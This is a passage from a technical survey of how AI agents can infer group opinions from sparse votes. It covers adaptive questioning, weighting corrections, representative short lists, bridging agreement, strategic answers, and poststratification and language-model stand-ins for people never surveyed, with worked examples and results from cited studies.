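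Ding and colleagues define "hardest" by how much a person's own answers improve the predictions about that person, so the definition partly explains the wide range in the last column. The difference between random and clustered selection is still meaningful, because both are evaluated on the same people. Clustering probably helps because people with unusual views fall into small clusters of their own, so the software asks them directly more often. That works when the agent can ask half the group. If it can reach only one person in a thousand, it can't ask most of the people with unusual views, and the benefit would probably be much smaller.

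Planning several rounds ahead helped Wang and colleagues but made no difference here. When 10% of people answered, overall accuracy was 48.8% with greedy selection and 48.5% with planning. This may be because a question for a whole group has to suit many people at once, which leaves less to gain from planning the sequence.

### When the model is wrong

Every method that chooses questions by expected information gain relies on a model's predictions. Suppose the model divides residents into two camps and predicts that 95% of each want to keep the library open. Asking about the library then has an expected gain of zero, so the agent never asks. If 100 of the 1,000 residents in fact want to close it, the agent won't find out, however many other questions it asks.

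A poor model can make deliberate questions worse than random ones. When Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B without their extra training to choose questions in the guessing game, its accuracy on hard targets was almost 15% lower than with random questions. They also prove a bound that explains the risk. Let S be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target answers, p the model's distribution of answers and q the true one. Then, for the questions that look best in simulation,

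$$\mathbb{E}_q[S] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[S] - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[S^2]\;\chi^2(q \,\|\, p)},$$

where χ² measures the mismatch between q and p. Good results in simulation guarantee good results with real people only if the mismatch is small.

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, show how this works with real survey answers. They start from 2,058 *personas*, detailed profiles based on real Americans, and have GPT-5-mini estimate how each persona would answer 91 questions from the World Values Survey. Their method represents a new respondent as a weighted mixture of personas. After each answer, it multiplies each persona's weight by the estimated probability that the persona would have given that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Because the language model can estimate personas' answers to any question, the method works for questions that nobody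 has answered yet.

The table compares ways of choosing questions for 17,692 real respondents, with five target questions. Each score is a *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the method gave to the person's real answer. Lower is better, and giving each of the four possible answers an equal chance would score 1.386.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
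| Personas, greedy | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Personas, same well-chosen list for everyone | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Best adaptive test | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.006 |

The personas did better than the adaptive tests, even though the tests had data on each question from more than 70,000 respondents. Greedy questions were best at first, but by 15 questions the fixed list did better. When the respondents were simulated from the personas, greedy questions stayed ahead until every question had been used. Wang, Wu and Zeevi therefore attribute the reversal to the mismatch between personas and real people. The early answers concentrate the weights on the wrong personas, and the later greedy questions only refine those weights. A fixed list covers a wider range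 of questions because it doesn't depend on the early answers.

The differences are small: at 20 questions, the fixed list gave the real answer a typical probability of 37.6%, compared with 36.8% for greedy selection. The fixed list's log loss rose from 0.977 to 0.998 as it grew from 20 questions to 86, which shouldn't happen with a correct model, since extra answers can't make its predictions worse on average. Overconfidence makes this increase much larger. When the researchers replaced each persona's probabilities with a single most likely answer and a little noise, the fixed list's log loss rose from 1.03 after five questions to 1.47 after all 86, which is worse than giving every option the same probability.

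Ding and colleagues found a related problem in one of their baselines, in which a language model predicted each person's missing answers separately and then treated those predictions as real answers, in effect learning from its own guesses. Its probabilities often became less reliable as the rounds went on.

### Correcting for the choice of questions

Adaptive questioning also biases simple averages, because the votes no longer come from a random sample. Suppose 800 residents are easy to predict and 90% of them support a proposal, while another 200 are hard to predict and evenly split, so overall support is 82%. An agent seeking informative answers asks 80 of the first group and 100 of the second, and gets 72 + 50 = 122 votes in favour out of 180, or 68%. This estimate is too low because the hard-to-predict residents cast more than half of the votes, though they are only a fifth of the population.

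*Inverse-probability weighting* removes this bias. If the agent asks person i about the proposal with probability $\pi_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", the estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{asked}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, the probabilities are 10% and 50%, so the votes get weights of 10 and 2. The estimate is (72 × 10 + 50 × 2)/1,000, which is 82%.

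*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the weights add variance. If the agent had asked only eight of the 800 predictable residents, each of their votes would have a weight of 100, and one careless answer would move the estimate by ten points. The weights also correct only for whom the agent asked, not for who chose to answer.

A more basic problem is that the greedy methods above always ask the question with the highest score. The probability of asking is therefore either one or zero, and no weight can recover the views of people the agent was certain not to ask. The agent can avoid this by drawing questions and people at random, with higher probabilities for the informative ones, or by choosing a share of the questions purely at random.

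Suppose two of each resident's ten questions are chosen at random. With a fixed list of 30 proposals, this gives about 67 random votes on each. In the library example, the model would predict about three votes of the 67 for closing it, and the real number would be about seven. That difference suggests the mistake but could still be chance. With 1,000 proposals, each would get only two random votes, far too few to estimate its approval rate. But the 2,000 random votes together can show how much too high or too low the predictions are overall, to within about two percentage points. They can also be used to correct predictions for groups of proposals. If 400 random votes on transport show ten points less support than the model predicted for those same votes, the agent can lower its transport estimates by about ten points. Random votes are also a fairer held-out set for testing accuracy than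 votes on questions the model picked.

It is less clear whether to reweight the data used to train the prediction model. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) warns that some adaptive methods might never find the best predictor, even with unlimited answers, and uses weights to prevent this. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that the bias hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help large neural networks, where it helps prevent overfitting. An agent might therefore train its model on unweighted votes but use weights, or randomly sampled votes, to estimate any approval rate it reports.

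People who answer more questions can also have more influence. In the simple score that Salganik and Levy's website displays, someone who answers 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who answers once. Accepting only ten responses from each person and dropping anyone who gave fewer would have prevented this, but they would have lost about three quarters of their data. Their full model instead estimates each person's preferences first and then averages over people. In their two case studies, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.95, so the heavy users changed the results little. A campaign group that set out to answer thousands of questions could change them much more.

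Cluster-based selection needs a similar correction. Ding and colleagues' method selects the person at the centre of each cluster, so a simple average of the answers gives a cluster of five people as much weight as a cluster of 50. Weighting each answer by cluster size corrects this, but it assumes that the person at the centre is typical of the rest. Asking a few randomly chosen members of the larger clusters would test that assumption.

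## From inferred votes to a collective decision

After an agent fills in the vote matrix, it still has to use it to make a decision, and few decisions depend on the whole matrix. The city in the town meeting might want to choose one proposal to fund, rank the best ten, or make a short list that reflects the range of opinion. Each of these decisions requires different information about the votes.

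### What a winner or a ranking needs

Estimating all 1,000 approval rates to within five percentage points would take about 278 votes from each resident. Finding the most popular proposals takes fewer, because the city doesn't need to know whether an unpopular proposal has 10% support or 20%. It could collect 30 votes on every proposal, keep the best 50, and collect 278 votes on each of those. That takes 43,900 votes, or 44 per resident. A popular proposal might do badly in the first round, but a proposal with 80% approval has less than a 3% chance of scoring below 65% on 30 votes.

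Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) studied how much communication common voting rules need. Each voter has to send at most one full ballot. With 1,000 proposals, a ballot takes about 10 bits if it names one favourite, 1,000 if it approves or rejects each proposal, and about 8,500 if it ranks them all. Bits are a poor measure of effort, though, because a voter has to read all 1,000 proposals before naming a favourite.

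Close contests limit how many votes the city can leave uncollected. If two proposals are tied and one resident has yet to vote on them, that resident's votes decide the winner. In the worst case, then, the city must collect every vote on both proposals to be certain of the winner.

### Short lists that represent people

If 51% of participants approve one set of statements and 49% approve another, a list of the most popular statements will come entirely from the first set. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* treats choosing a short list as electing a committee and requires *justified representation*. For N participants and a list of k statements, this means that whenever at least N/k participants approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the list. If a city picks five proposals and 200 of its 1,000 residents want a swimming pool, at least one of those 200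 must approve one of the five.

This requirement is weak, since the other 199 may get nothing. *Extended justified representation* also covers larger groups. If at least ℓN/k people have ℓ approved statements in common, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ statements on the list. In the city, 490 residents with two or more favourites in common count as a group with ℓ = 2.

To check a list, the agent needs to know, for each omitted statement, how many people approve it but nothing on the list. Approval rates don't provide that number. Suppose the list has two places, half the residents approve only statement A, and the other half approve only B and C. All three have 50% approval, but a list of B and C leaves half the residents with nothing they approve. The agent can discover this only if the same people vote on at least two of the three.

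Organisers who fix all the questions in advance can't know which pairs matter. A set of 1,000 proposals contains 499,500 pairs, and a resident who votes on ten proposals covers 45 pairs, so covering every pair once would take at least 11,100 residents. Longer lists can require many more questionnaires. For some list lengths, the number needed grows at least as fast as K¹¹, where K is the number of statements, so doubling K multiplies this minimum by about 2,000.

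An adaptive method avoids this growth. It uses a score to which a person who approves h statements on the list contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h, so each additional statement the person approves adds less than the one before.

1. Start with any k statements.
2. Show new participants the current list and a few other statements.
3. From their votes, estimate how much each outside statement would add to the average score. Bring in the best one and drop the listed statement whose removal costs least.
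4. Stop when no outside statement would add as much as 1/k.

The stopping rule guarantees justified representation. If N/k people all approved the same statement but nothing on the list, adding that statement would raise each of their scores by 1 and the average score by at least 1/k, so the method would not have stopped.

For a fixed list length, the number of participants needed grows only in proportion to K log K, but the constants are very large. With five places, ten votes per person and a 5% risk of failure, the bound for the town meeting is about 73 billion participants. It falls to about 210 million if the guarantee covers only groups twice as large. Both figures are for the least favourable pattern of votes.

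The method did much better in tests on 13 Polis conversations, with between 87 and 1,000 participants who cast 20 votes each. A refined version reused old votes and showed promising statements more often. In 83% of cases, its lists met a condition that guarantees extended justified representation. Lists of the most popular statements met it in 62% of cases, even when chosen with access to every vote. Inferred votes filled in for missing ones, which may make these conversations easier than real ones. The researchers also removed comments with over 60% approval, because such comments make representation trivial.

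They also combined votes from two politically opposed Reddit forums. About a quarter of voters approved at most one of the ten most popular comments. The list chosen by the adaptive method with complete information reduced that share to under a tenth.

An agent could instead infer the missing votes and then apply an ordinary committee rule. The researchers doubt that this could provide comparable guarantees. A model that treats a small group's votes as noise will fill in the wrong votes for that group, and the committee rule then uses those votes to decide whether the group is represented. The adaptive method doesn't depend on a model to infer votes, but it needs control over who sees which statements, and its guarantee doesn't cover statements submitted too late for enough people to vote on.

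Another way to avoid inference is to consider every way of filling in the matrix. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) distinguishes lists that *possibly* provide justified representation, under at least one completion of the votes, from lists that *necessarily* provide it, under all completions. In one model of incomplete votes, a computer can check both in a reasonable time. But with ten votes per proposal, at most 50 residents have a recorded approval for anything on a list of five. Hundreds of the others might approve nothing on the list and all approve the same proposal outside it, so no list in the town meeting would necessarily provide justified representation.

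### Lists with newly written statements

All these methods choose among statements that participants submitted, so a compromise that nobody wrote down can't win. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have a language model write the statements. Their method relies on two kinds of query:

- A *discriminative query* takes a person and a statement and returns the rating that this person would give it. This is elicitation inference for a single cell.
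- A *generative query* takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

With 100 people and five places, the process first requests a statement for r = 20. It assigns this statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes them, and repeats with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

If the answers to the queries are perfect, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means each of the k statements represents an equal share of the N people, up to rounding. In addition, for any statement anyone could write and any rating level, fewer than N/k people rate that statement at this level or higher and their assigned statement below it.

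To see why, suppose such a group existed, and consider the round in which the process first removed one of its members. The whole group was still present when that round began, so at least N/k of the remaining people rated some statement at the level or higher. The generative query must have returned a statement that did at least as well. Everyone removed in that round therefore rated their assigned statement at the level or higher, including the group's member, which contradicts the assumption.

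Each generative query has to cover many people's opinions at once. For a list of five statements and 1,000 residents, no process can guarantee representation if each generative query covers 160 people or fewer. Fish and colleagues prove this with artificial populations in which any small group has a statement that appeals only to its members. If opinions have a more regular structure, a random sample is enough. The sample's size doesn't depend on the population, but it grows roughly with k⁴, where k is the length of the list, so doubling the list requires a sample about 16 times as large.

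In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy. Participants answered four open questions, wrote a three-sentence statement and rated five example statements on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". GPT-4o then predicted ratings it had not seen, with an average error of 0.93 levels. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, and 83.3% of the time when both were of the same statement, so its accuracy did not come only from recognising popular statements.

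A single prompt didn't produce good statements, because the model was poor at finding people who could agree. The team grouped participants with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

A new sample of 100 residents rated the five resulting statements. After the team matched each statement to 20 people, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The team chose the matching that gave the highest average rating, which inflates the result. As a baseline, they had GPT-4o write five statements directly from all the answers. With the same kind of matching, 78 people were satisfied with their statement. The elaborate process therefore added relatively little to what the language model and the matching achieved.

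The experiment also took more of participants' time than the phrase "few queries" suggests. The median participant spent 26 minutes on the survey, long enough to cast about 156 votes at ten seconds each. But the team could then predict participants' ratings of any number of new statements.

Errors in the queries weaken the guarantee. According to *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), if predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels and generated statements can fall up to δ levels short of the best, no process can guarantee that the shortfall in a group's representation stays below 2β + δ. The β counts twice because the model may overrate a group's assigned statement and underrate the alternative. β is a maximum error, but even the average error of 0.93 levels, used as a rough value for β, gives a possible shortfall of nearly two levels out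 of seven before adding δ.

### Agreement across groups

When the aim is common ground, an agent may prefer statements that every group accepts. *Max-min bridging agreement* ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate across groups. If $q_{jg}$ is the approval rate of statement j in group g, its score is

$$b_j = \min_g q_{jg}.$$

If a statement's score is its lowest approval rate in any group, a statement with 90% approval among homeowners and 40% among tenants scores 40%, and one with 60% in both groups scores 60%, whatever the size of the groups. Blair and Larson (2026) apply the same principle to individuals in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, searching for a statement that is as acceptable as possible to the least satisfied person.

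Because the score is a minimum, it is sensitive to errors. If 60% of a group approve a statement and the agent has 50 random votes from the group, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. Some groups' estimates will be too low by chance, and the score is the lowest estimate. The agent then picks the statements with the highest scores, which favours those whose errors happened to be positive. The table shows the combined effect for 100 statements with a true approval of 60% in every group. The values are medians, calculated with a normal approximation and independent errors.

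| Number of groups | Score of a typical statement | Score of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 54% | 66% |
| 5 | 52% | 62% |
| 10 | 50% | 58% |

With three groups, the typical score is six points too low and the winning score is six points too high. A slightly better statement, with 65% approval in every group, would typically score 59% and lose to whichever other statement's score is most overestimated. The smallest group also has a disproportionate effect on the ranking, because its estimates vary most.

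Predicted votes can reduce this random error, but they introduce other errors, such as making a small group look too much like everyone else. The most reliable check is to collect new votes on the selected statements, because the random errors that helped those statements get selected don't affect the new votes.

Konya and colleagues also propose a softer score. With $s_g$ for the group's share of the population, it is

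$$R_j = \frac{\sum_g e^{\lambda(b_j-q_{jg})}\,s_g^{\kappa}\,q_{jg}}{\sum_g e^{\lambda(b_j-q_{jg})}\,s_g^{\kappa}}.$$

If λ = 0 and κ = 1, the score is the overall approval rate. If κ = 0, it approaches the lowest group approval rate as λ grows. For three groups with approval rates of 70%, 60% and 40%, the score is 53% when λ = 2 and κ = 0. If the agent mistakenly estimates the last group's approval at 30%, the minimum falls by ten points and the score by about six. The score is therefore less sensitive to such errors than the minimum, but it also gives less protection to the group that agrees least.

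### Drafting policies for AI assistants

In 2023, Konya and colleagues used bridging agreement to draft policies on how AI assistants should handle three sensitive subjects. Each run took about two weeks and involved at least 1,500 people, who cast nearly 100,000 votes.

| Subject | Participants | Cost of recruitment | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
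| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The process used inference mainly at the start. Between 250 and 300 people answered open questions and voted on some of one another's answers. The prediction model estimated every group's approval of every answer, and the team selected the answers with the highest bridging agreement. GPT-4 turned these into 30–40 possible clauses, from which the team chose 7–15. Experts revised this draft, and 250–300 people gave feedback in a second dialogue. Finally, about 1,000 new participants voted directly on each clause and on the whole policy. The support figures in the table come from these direct votes.

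These figures are good evidence that the participants accepted the policies, but much weaker evidence about the accuracy of the inferred votes, because experts, members of the public and the team had all changed the text in the meantime. The project also had no comparison policy drafted without inference. In some of the final dialogues, the team asked people about the policy before and after they evaluated its clauses, and support was higher the second time. The figures therefore reflect the opinions of people who had studied the policy rather than first reactions.

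The final samples were large enough to make differences between the larger groups informative. On medical advice, 80% of men and 70% of women supported the policy. With more than 400 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. But the lowest score can only reflect groups the team measured. The racial categories were White, Black and "Other", so a policy that Hispanic Americans disliked could have scored well. Hispanic people made up 7% of the participants, compared with 19% of the population.

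### Common ground between peacebuilders

The project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which ran from April to July 2024, had a more difficult setting. Konya and colleagues divided the participants into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, partly to build trust, and about 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

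Because one wrong prediction for a small subgroup could exclude a good statement, the team added a second measure of common ground, taken from the Community Notes feature of the social network X. It uses a factor model to separate a statement's slant towards one side from the support it has regardless of side. The team looked for statements with little slant and a lot of support. A statement went forward if it did well on either this measure or the first one.

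A language model condensed the selected statements, and native speakers and representatives of the different sides reviewed the wording. All participants could then vote on every final statement. The table shows the results for five demands to world leaders. To calculate the last column, the team gave each person's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. They averaged the points within each group and then across the three groups, so that each group counted equally.

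| Demand | Lowest approval in any group | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| An international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 |
| Civil society's inclusion in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 |

The demands had very similar approval rates, although the ceasefire mattered far more to the participants than the rest. An agent that used only bridging agreement would have ranked the inclusion of civil society first and the ceasefire fourth. Bridging agreement also tends to favour mild, abstract statements, as the team acknowledges, because people with opposing views can accept them without conceding much. The process still produced some pointed statements. A call to end the occupation and settlement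 expansion had at least 84% approval in every group, though this was the lowest score of the ten statements in the two final lists.

The direct vote would have shown if the model had overestimated a statement's support. But if the model had wrongly rejected a statement, participants would never have had the chance to vote for it, and the results would have looked just as good. As a partial remedy for high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's original statements as well as the generated list, and adopting the list only if the votes on those original statements don't reveal a large enough group that lacks representation. If there are many statements, the agent would again need to sample them, perhaps focusing on those the model only narrowly rejected.

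### When people answer strategically

All of this assumes that people answer honestly. A false answer changes only one cell in a complete vote, but it can have a much larger effect when votes are sparse. Suppose 20 campaigners in the town meeting support a proposal that only 30% of the other 980 residents want. If everyone votes, the proposal gets 31%. If it has ten honest votes, three of them in favour, and all 20 campaigners vote on it too, it gets 23 out of 30, or 77%. Assigning proposals at random largely prevents this, because each campaigner then has only a 1% chance of seeing the proposal.

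A prediction model allows subtler manipulation, because a vote most affects predictions for people who seem similar to the voter. Homeowners could vote like tenants on several familiar proposals, then support one that tenants oppose. The model would then predict more support among tenants, which would raise the proposal's bridging agreement. This would be hard to detect, because most of the homeowners' votes would look like those of ordinary tenants.

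Fickinger and colleagues analyse the problem in their multi-principal assistance games, where people first demonstrate what they want through their actions and a robot then tries to maximise the total benefit to all of them. They apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard about rules under which everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do. Such a rule must choose between only two outcomes, let one person choose among a set of lotteries over outcomes, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds. The theorem still applies when a model infers people's preferences, because the model is part of the rule that turns answers into an outcome.

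Misleading such an agent can be easy. Suppose three residents state what share of a budget should go to parks, and the agent takes the average. Two honestly answer 20% and 30%. The third wants 40%, but answering honestly would make the average 30%. The third resident can instead answer 3 × 40 − 20 − 30 = 70%, which makes the average exactly 40%. Fickinger and colleagues use the same idea against a common method for learning from demonstrations, which matches the average features of what people do. A computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time. In one of their experiments, a simulated person gained by misleading the robot when paired with one partner, but did best by being honest when paired with another.

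Taking the median instead of the average would solve the parks problem. The median of 20, 30 and 40 is 30, and it remains 30 if the third resident claims to want 70. This works when each person has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Fickinger and colleagues consider that restriction unrealistic for many tasks, where people may like two very different outcomes and dislike everything in between.

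Their own remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Let w be the weight a person gives to the direct result of their own action, relative to its effect on the agent's decision. Suppose benefits are whole numbers between 0 and M. A person who misrepresents a preference in a single action loses at least one unit, weighted by w, and can gain at most M units from the agent's response. If w is greater than M, honesty is always best.

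Even a smaller weight makes lying pay less often. For example, suppose three people vote for one of three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. Voting for a second choice can pay only when the other two votes are split between that option and the worst one. An honest vote then creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average, so lying pays if the second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If people also receive the value of the option they vote for, with weight w = 1, lying pays only if twice the value of the second choice exceeds the value of the first plus 1/3, which is true for a ninth of all possible sets.

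Such consequences are hard to build into a consultation. Clicking "agree" has the same direct effect on a resident whether or not the answer is honest. The city could give more weight to behaviour, such as how often people take the bus, but that reveals little about what they think of bus lanes that don't exist yet. Charging people for strong votes would make lying expensive, but it would also give wealthy residents more influence.

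The two-outcome exception in Gibbard's theorem is more practical. If the city decides in advance to adopt every shortlisted proposal with at least 60% approval, and asks residents directly for a yes or no on each, a resident who judges the proposals independently has no reason to lie. Residents may still have a reason to lie at the earlier stage, where the inferred votes determine the short list.

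## Estimating the views of people who were never asked

In the example city, 499,000 of the 500,000 residents never joined the online meeting, so a model has no votes from them to use. The city can still estimate how many of them would support a proposal, either by asking some of them or by assuming something about how they compare with the people who took part.

Random sampling needs the fewest assumptions. If every resident is equally likely to get the question and everyone replies, the people who reply differ from the rest only by chance, and 385 answers will usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true figure. In practice, most people don't reply. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports that response rates to American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. As with votes that participants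 skip, the estimate will be too high if supporters are more likely to answer than opponents, and calling more people won't correct the error.

The best-known failure of this kind is from 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal survey and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. The replies came mostly from the magazine's subscribers and from people who owned cars or telephones.

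### Weighting and poststratification

*Weighting* corrects for known differences between the people who answered and the population. In an earlier example, homeowners made up 70% of participants but only 50% of the city, which raised estimated support from 60% to 68%. If each homeowner's answer counts 0.71 times (0.5/0.7) and each tenant's counts 1.67 times (0.5/0.3), the estimate returns to 60%.

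Usually several characteristics matter at once, and some combinations of them have very few participants. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* (MRP) deals with this in three steps:

1. Divide the population into cells, such as tenants over 40.
2. Estimate support in each cell with a regression model that also uses answers from similar cells.
3. Average the estimates, weighting each cell by its size in the population.

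If cell j has $N_j$ people and estimated support $\hat{q}_j$, the result is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{q}_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

Here is an example with four cells and 1,000 participants.

| Cell | Share of city | Participants | Support among participants | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners, 40 and over | 30% | 500 | 40% | 40% |
| Homeowners, under 40 | 20% | 200 | 60% | 60% |
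| Tenants, under 40 | 30% | 295 | 80% | 80% |
| Tenants, 40 and over | 20% | 5 | 20% | 50% |

Only five older tenants took part, and one of them supports the proposal. In the other cells, support is 20 points higher among younger people than older ones, and 20 points higher among tenants than homeowners. This pattern suggests 60% support among older tenants. A multilevel model takes a weighted average of that 60% and the 20% support among the five respondents. If the pattern counts as much as 15 answers, the estimate is (5 × 20% + 15 × 60%)/20 = 50%. With many cells, the model can estimate from the data how much weight to give the pattern.

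Average support among participants is 55.7%. Weighting the raw cell averages by census shares gives 52%, and weighting the model's estimates gives 58%. The model's answer is also more stable. If one more of the five older tenants had said yes, it would have risen by one point, compared with four for the estimate from raw averages.

### The Xbox election study

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues tested MRP on a very unrepresentative sample. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, they ran a daily poll on the Xbox games console and collected 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

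Correcting for sex alone with ordinary weighting would have meant giving each woman's answer 15 times the weight of a man's. By the usual approximation, the weighted sample would then have been only as precise as a balanced sample less than a quarter of its size.

The researchers instead used sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote to divide the population into 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents. They estimated support for Barack Obama in each cell and took the cell sizes from exit polls at the previous election. On the day before the election, their estimate of his share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare among games console users, they estimated his support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in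 the 2012 exit poll.

But conditions were unusually good, because the sample was enormous and three of the eight characteristics were political. A person's last vote strongly predicts their next one, while most proposals in a town meeting have no comparable predictor. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues also could check their estimates against only one election.

### Differences that the cells do not record

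MRP assumes that the people who answer are a random sample of their cell. Suppose half the people in every cell trust the council, and 70% of them support a proposal, compared with 30% of the rest. True support is then 50%. If people who trust the council are three times as likely to take part, they make up 75% of participants, and measured support is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. The error is ten points in every cell, so neither census weights nor more participants would remove it.

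The city could add trust to the cells, but it would need to know how many residents of each age and tenure trust the council, which a census doesn't measure. Party posed a similar problem in the Xbox data, but exit polls record it. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that adjusting for party as well as demographics removed much of the apparent movement in support during the campaign. That movement came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates, not from changes of mind. Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, also conclude that campaign events in 2012 changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote.

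### Language models as stand-ins

MRP needs survey answers to the question being estimated, and the city can't run a survey for each of 1,000 proposals. A language model needs only the text of a proposal and a description of a person, like the personas described earlier. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), which started much of this work, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model, the backstories of different kinds of people. They reported that its answers reproduced the distribution of opinion in a wide variety of groups.

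*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment that tests whether such predictions do better than a small sample. Gudiño-Rosero first published the experiment with two colleagues in 2024, and the models date from that period. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on some participants' choices, along with their age, sex, education, location and political orientation, then used the models to predict other participants' choices from the same characteristics.

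After training on half the participants, Llama-2 predicted 77% of the other half's choices correctly, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon predicted about 70%. In most comparisons, the models did better than a rule that assumes people always choose the policies of the candidate on their side. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same programme, where that rule doesn't help.

The group result matters more here. A policy's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which people chose it. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose policy i over policy j, then

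$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}.$$

The researchers compared the win rates from a sample with those from all 267 people, using R², the squared correlation across policies. For a random 5% of participants, R² was about 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining people raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions raised R² by seven to ten percentage points.

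The sample and the predictions together recovered the group's win rates better than the sample alone, but the sample alone gave very poor estimates. A 5% sample of the 267 people is only 13 people. Their choices include each policy only about 13 times, so its win rate has a standard error of about 14 points. Much of the improvement probably comes from smoothing out this noise, and a simpler model trained on the same choices might have produced some of it.

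R² can also be high when the estimates are far from the true values. If three policies have true win rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, estimates of 45%, 50% and 55% score 100%, although they shrink the gap between the least and most popular policies from 40 points to 10. The "population" consisted of the 267 volunteers, as Gudiño-Rosero makes clear, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can recover the views of Brazilians in general.

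The predictions were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. The predictions improved the win rates more when the model also had some of a person's own choices, so a few votes evidently reveal a lot that age, sex and politics do not.

### How political divisions survive when variety is lost

In *Large language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) examined the variety of simulated opinions as well as their accuracy. They used policy choices made by 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. They gave a language model each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and had it make the same 20 choices. Unlike in the Brazilian experiment above, they didn't train the models on anyone's choices. They tested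 nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families on the Chilean data, and three of these on the French and Brazilian data.

In the main Chilean comparison, the models made the same choice as the person they represented 51–57% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. On a smaller set of held-out choices, several versions of the three selected models scored between 53% and 61%. Predicting the more popular policy, as estimated from the same participants' other choices, scored 68%.

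To measure variety, the researchers placed people and policies on a two-dimensional map, so that people who made similar choices were close together. They made separate maps for the real and simulated participants and lined them up using the policies. In the primary comparisons, the simulated participants' positions had 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of real people's positions. Even at 10.5%, simulated participants were typically about a third as far from the centre as real people. The simulated variance was also smaller in all 270 refits with different random starting points.

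Qwen3-32B's simulated Chileans had 6.2% of the real variance, but the distance between the average left-wing and the average right-wing person was 59% of the real distance. This can happen when a model removes most of the variation within each camp. Suppose that, on a single scale, left-wing people average −1 and right-wing people +1, and opinions within each equally large camp have a standard deviation of 2. The variance is 1 between the camps and 4 within them, for a total of 5. If a model gives everyone their camp's average opinion, the gap between the camps stays the same, but the variance falls to 1, a fifth of the original. If the gap also shrinks to 59% of its size, the variance falls to 0.35, or 7% of the original.

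Something similar happens with individual choices. If 60% of the left and 30% of the right prefer a policy, a model that always picks a group's most likely answer will have everyone on the left choose it and nobody on the right. This exaggerates the political division and removes the dissenters on both sides. In one of the Chilean tests, the policy ratings of the simulated left and right were about 2.7 times as far apart as those of the real left and right.

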